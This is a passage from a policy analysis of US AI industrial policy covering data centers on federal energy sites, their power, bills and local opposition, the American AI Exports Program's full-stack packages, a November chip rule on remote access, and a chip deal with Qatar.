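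The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, and chose four of them that July, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Portsmouth, the site furthest along, was not among the four.

| Site | Result |
|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Ground broken in March 2026; SB Energy to build 10 gigawatts of data centers |
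| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield chosen in July 2026 for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for 1 gigawatt |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Department turned down all proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Department requested proposals in September 2025 |

On Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy said only that it was putting its resources into Ohio and Kentucky. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department hasn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The two surrounding counties are adopting two-year bans on data centers that don't apply in the city.

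At Portsmouth, the government leased out land and also used trade policy to find capital. The gas plant there is to receive $33.3 billion in Japanese funding under the US-Japan trade deal, according to the Department of Energy (2026). But SoftBank, a Japanese company that was already a Stargate partner, might have invested some of this money anyway.

The lack of a clean power condition has had a large effect. The Portsmouth site is to have at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. If the plants run at 90% of capacity and emit a typical 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 29 million tons a year, roughly 0.6% of US energy emissions. Even without Biden's conditions, none of the sites looks likely to meet his 2027 target.

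### The effect on the economy

The construction boom helps American manufacturing less than its size suggests. Chips make up much of the cost of an AI data center, and builders still import a lot of their computing equipment, so part of that spending doesn't add to US output.

This weakens the claim that data centers are a way to rebuild American industry, at least until American factories make more of the equipment. It has less bearing on the security argument for having computing capacity at home, or on what people will eventually do with the computers.

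Permanent jobs are also few, with about one expected for every $170 million invested at Paducah. More than $100 billion of private investment there is expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

### Bills, water and consent

A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Opinion of data centers also seems to be getting worse. In a Pew survey that ended in August, 54% called them mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

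Opponents' main worry is electricity bills. Utilities usually spread the cost of new power plants and lines over all their customers, so households can end up paying for equipment built for a data center, especially if it closes early. The administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies provide their own power, pay for the lines and keep paying even if they use less power than planned. Biden's order had a similar rule for federal sites. If companies keep the pledge, it deals with most of the problem, but state regulators set the rates and will have to enforce it. The pledge also doesn't stop data centers from pushing up the price of gas for everyone else.

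Officials go further and say that these projects will lower bills by sending spare power to the grid, but the planned capacities offer little support for this. Paducah would have 2 gigawatts of gas plants for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and its large batteries can only store electricity. Portsmouth would have 10 gigawatts of generation for 10 gigawatts of data centers, so little would be left for the grid once the campus is full.

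The water problem is easier to solve. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, so they need a constant supply of it. OpenAI says that Portsmouth will instead circulate coolant in a closed loop and cool it with fans, though the company hasn't explained the system in detail. However, fan cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling in hot weather.

Consent is a harder problem, because residents live with the noise and pollution while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Supporters reply that data centers pay local taxes, and that if every town could refuse, nobody could build power lines or railways either. That is a fair argument for compensating neighbors well. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has promised $40 million in community benefits, about 0.1% of the cost of the power plant alone. OpenAI has also considered calling data centers "compute campuses" (Hale,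 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*), but a new name seems unlikely to change many minds.

The administration is using federal land partly to get around local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Local zoning has less force there, but states keep some control. Kentucky's utility regulator, for example, must still approve the power agreement for Paducah. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause all data center permits until new safeguards are in place. Overriding local objections may speed up a few large sites, but it risks more state restrictions on other data centers.

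### Is clearing the way industrial policy?

Faster permits count as industrial policy if they favor particular industries. Trump's order favors AI data centers and their suppliers, as part of what it calls "bold, large-scale industrial plans."

Government help probably made little difference to Abilene, which was under construction before Trump took office. The government played a substantial part in Portsmouth, which depends on federal land and on funding from a trade deal, although private companies will own everything built on the site.

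## Exporting the American AI stack

The third premise behind American AI policy is that foreign use of American AI secures the American lead. The AI Action Plan's third pillar, on international diplomacy and security, largely rests on this premise. The Plan told the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reported. The pillar also calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and suggests secondary tariffs on allies that sell China what American companies can't. It is hard to promote exports and control them at the same time because computing power is easy to rent out across borders.

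### What the order offers exporters

Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that cover all five layers of the stack. They must name target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, state how much of the hardware comes from American factories, list the federal help they want, and comply with export controls. The secretary of commerce chooses the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science office.

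The order promises chosen packages priority access to help from three agencies. The Export-Import Bank makes loans and guarantees other lenders' loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can buy equity, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order provides no new money for these agencies.

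The Export-Import Bank has the most room to lend. When a foreign telecom company borrows from a commercial bank to buy American servers, the Export-Import Bank can guarantee the loan, which lowers the buyer's interest rate and puts the risk of default on American taxpayers. The bank is allowed to have up to $135 billion outstanding and had used about $34.1 billion of that, according to Institute for Progress figures in The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports with billions in EXIM financing*. But the remaining $101 billion or so has to serve all American exporters, including aircraft makers. As of June 2026, the bank hadn't disclosed how much would go to AI or named any customers.

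### What is left of "full-stack"

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program, launched it on October 21, 2025, and took proposals from April to June 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. The agency received 78 applications. Officials said this was more than they had expected, while former Commerce officials said it was far fewer than they had expected, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin.

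Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, about two months later than its own timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Because of an executive order, Commerce now uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI" in its documents, but the products are the same.

American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", as Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Companies on the menu can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders. However, the International Trade Administration's call for proposals, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), doesn't guarantee them a license, a loan or a customer. It also doesn't limit the number of packages, and priority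 is worth less when more companies have it.

A package on the menu has to cover all five layers, but a buyer can choose to buy only some of them. The call for proposals sets no minimum number of companies, lets one company supply several layers, and counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer. Salesforce's package looks close to what the company was already selling. It uses Salesforce's own cloud architecture and agent platform, data tools from its subsidiary Informatica, and a mix of its own and other companies' models.

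Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. The full-stack requirement now applies to only one track of the program, so it is a poor guide to what foreign customers will buy. The change probably helps sales, since few governments want to buy everything from one group of companies. But it weakens the strategic argument, because the order aims to spread American technology, standards and governance models together, and a country that buys only American chips can run Chinese models on them.

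### How American the packages must be

The call for proposals applies different nationality tests to different layers.

| Layer | Main test |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking | Presumed American enough if US content is at least 51% of the value |
| Data pipelines and labeling | No companies from China or other "countries of concern" |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions |
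| Security | Same as for data |
| Applications | Same as for data |

The 51% hardware test is a presumption rather than a strict minimum. A package that meets it satisfies the American content part of the review. A package that falls short may still qualify, although Commerce may ask for changes. A strict minimum would have been awkward because TSMC makes so many of the best American-designed chips in Taiwan. If such chips make up 60% of the hardware's value and none of their manufacturing is American, the hardware can't exceed 40% US content, even if everything else in it is American.

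The rule for models also has exceptions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have a foreign owner if an American company handles deployment and support. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the lead supplier of hardware or provide the models as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. GPPi gives the example of the French company Mistral supplying models for a package aimed at France.

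The program is stricter about excluding China than about requiring the packages' contents to be American. Chinese companies can't be members, subcontractors or local partners, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model.

### The case for promoting exports

The main argument for the program is competition from China. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil criticize the program's design but call its strategic logic sound. They argue that China is trying to make its AI the default in Southeast Asia, Latin America and other contested markets. A chip shortage limits what China can offer, but it can combine the chips it does export with other digital infrastructure and state backing that American companies struggle to match.

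Supporters of exporting the American AI stack fear a repeat of 5G, where Chinese companies supplied mobile networks in much of the developing world. Washington later pressed other countries to stop using this equipment, with mixed results. Competing for a customer before it has built a network is usually cheaper than persuading it to replace one.

This comparison fits some layers of the stack better than others. Network equipment can stay in place for a decade or more. Data center buildings last even longer, but operators replace the chips every few years, and the main obstacle to changing suppliers is software written for Nvidia's products. Models are easier to replace, since a developer can often switch the model behind an application within weeks. Exports therefore probably create lasting ties when a bank or ministry builds its own systems around American products, and much weaker ones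 when it only rents a model.

Foreign sales also help pay for American research. But as long as AI chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably sell most of the exported chips at home, so exports raise its revenue by less than their full value.

### The November chip rule

On the day Commerce named the 33 packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security filed a new rule on chip exports. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau promises to promote American technology worldwide while protecting national security, and says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

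The rule is meant to close a gap in the controls. Chinese companies needed a license to import advanced chips, but they could rent the same chips in a data center in Malaysia. Singapore-based Megaspeed offers this service and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

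The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide a lot of computing power to foreign companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centers anywhere, but some press summaries get this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes a restriction on data centers in the embargoed countries. Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

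The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

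12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For the newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centers, because the rule adds their computing power together.

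The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. The exemption may be hard to police because a Chinese technology company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model. The data center operator would need to know what its customer is running.

The second requirement covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. It doesn't apply to chips for American-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. But these companies still need a license if they supply Chinese customers with computing power above the limit.

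The rule also formally rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the export of some AI models' weights. Morrison Foerster points out that parts of it survive, including the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The main change is that Trump's controls target particular countries and customers and leave the rest to individual deals.

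### How the controls also promote American companies

The exemption for American companies makes the rule a form of industrial policy. In Malaysia, an American cloud provider can receive chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The new license requirement also makes a place on the export menu more valuable, because companies on the menu can get faster license reviews.

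The drawback is that the rule casts suspicion on some of the most important potential customers. GPPi expects the export program to focus on large contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and two of those three now face a license requirement. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) warns that the limits on serving Chinese companies may hurt Thailand's data center expansion. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and a lower export control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

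China may retaliate too. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the U.S. Commerce Department filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Chips for Qatar

A week after filing the rule, Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies will operate. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

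The 300,000 chips would need roughly 0.6 gigawatts of power, assuming about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. That is a small fraction of the 10 gigawatts planned for Portsmouth, so the deal alone hardly threatens the American lead in computing capacity.

American companies would operate two-thirds of the chips and could decide who uses them, within the terms of the deal. QAI would have more say over its third but would still need American approval to replace or upgrade chips. Commerce could also slow deliveries if relations worsened, because 300,000 is a maximum. Qatar would gain more advanced computing power than most countries have, but it would lack technological sovereignty because it would need the US government's permission to maintain that power.

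The United States also takes on some risk. The second premise of its policy is that computing capacity should be on American soil, but these data centers would be in a region where Iran fired missiles at an American air base in June 2025. The customer checks are also important, because without them a Chinese company could try to rent computing power through an intermediary.

Government action made this deal possible, but only because the government had restricted the chips. The announcement specifies only chips, not American models or applications, so Qatar could become a large customer for American hardware without adopting the rest of the stack.

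### Would the deals happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil mainly object that the export program may get credit for deals that American companies would have made without it. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally that already bought from American technology companies. The 78 applications aren't evidence against this objection, because a company may want free publicity and faster licenses even if it doesn't need them.

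Supporters can reply that American companies don't face a normal market when a Chinese competitor has state backing. That is a good argument for loan guarantees in countries where buyers struggle to borrow, but a much weaker one in South Korea. Winter-Levy and Tawil would have each company name the specific obstacle to a deal and explain how federal help would remove it. This test should be easier to apply in the new track for single deals, where there is an actual buyer. But as Just Security also acknowledges, the deals that depend most on government support often have the weakest business case.

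A related complaint is that the program has no clear priority markets. In October 2025 Commerce asked in the Federal Register which countries should come first, and it received 238 comments. The call for proposals still named no countries, but it favored markets where American engagement could affect a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

Commerce may have good reasons to avoid a public list, which could offend the countries left off it. Companies also tend to know more than officials about where they can sell. But if companies choose, they will probably pick the most profitable markets, which are often rich allies. Vague criteria also make favoritism harder to detect. Commerce could reduce both problems by publishing its reasons for each choice, even if it kept the list of countries private.

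### What buyers fear

Kratsios, the White House science director, described the program as sharing a "sovereign AI stack" with the world while making America its "indispensable engine", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Foreign governments may notice that these aims conflict, because Washington can threaten to withhold technology that a country cannot do without.

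GPPi warns that the United States could make access to its most advanced technology conditional on buying the rest of the American stack, or use that access as leverage in trade talks. Washington has already restricted access to American AI, imposing export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 and later lifting them. Concern about American access to data also led France, after years of criticism, to switch its government health data platform from Microsoft's cloud to a domestic company.

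American officials can reply that buyers may choose individual layers and mix them with local products. European companies can also join the packages, and GPPi reports interest from Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens, among others. Washington is also seeking partners through Pax Silica, a State Department supply-chain initiative that Germany and the EU joined in June 2026. These options reduce dependence somewhat, but Washington would still control the supply of advanced American chips.

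Buying Chinese technology also creates dependence, though less so with open-weight models. A government that has downloaded such a model can keep running it on its own computers even if relations with China break down, though it may still worry about security flaws or want later versions. American companies can offer better models, and many buyers will accept some dependence to get them. More cautious governments would need a binding promise that Washington will cut off service only under stated conditions, and neither the order nor the call for proposals contains one.
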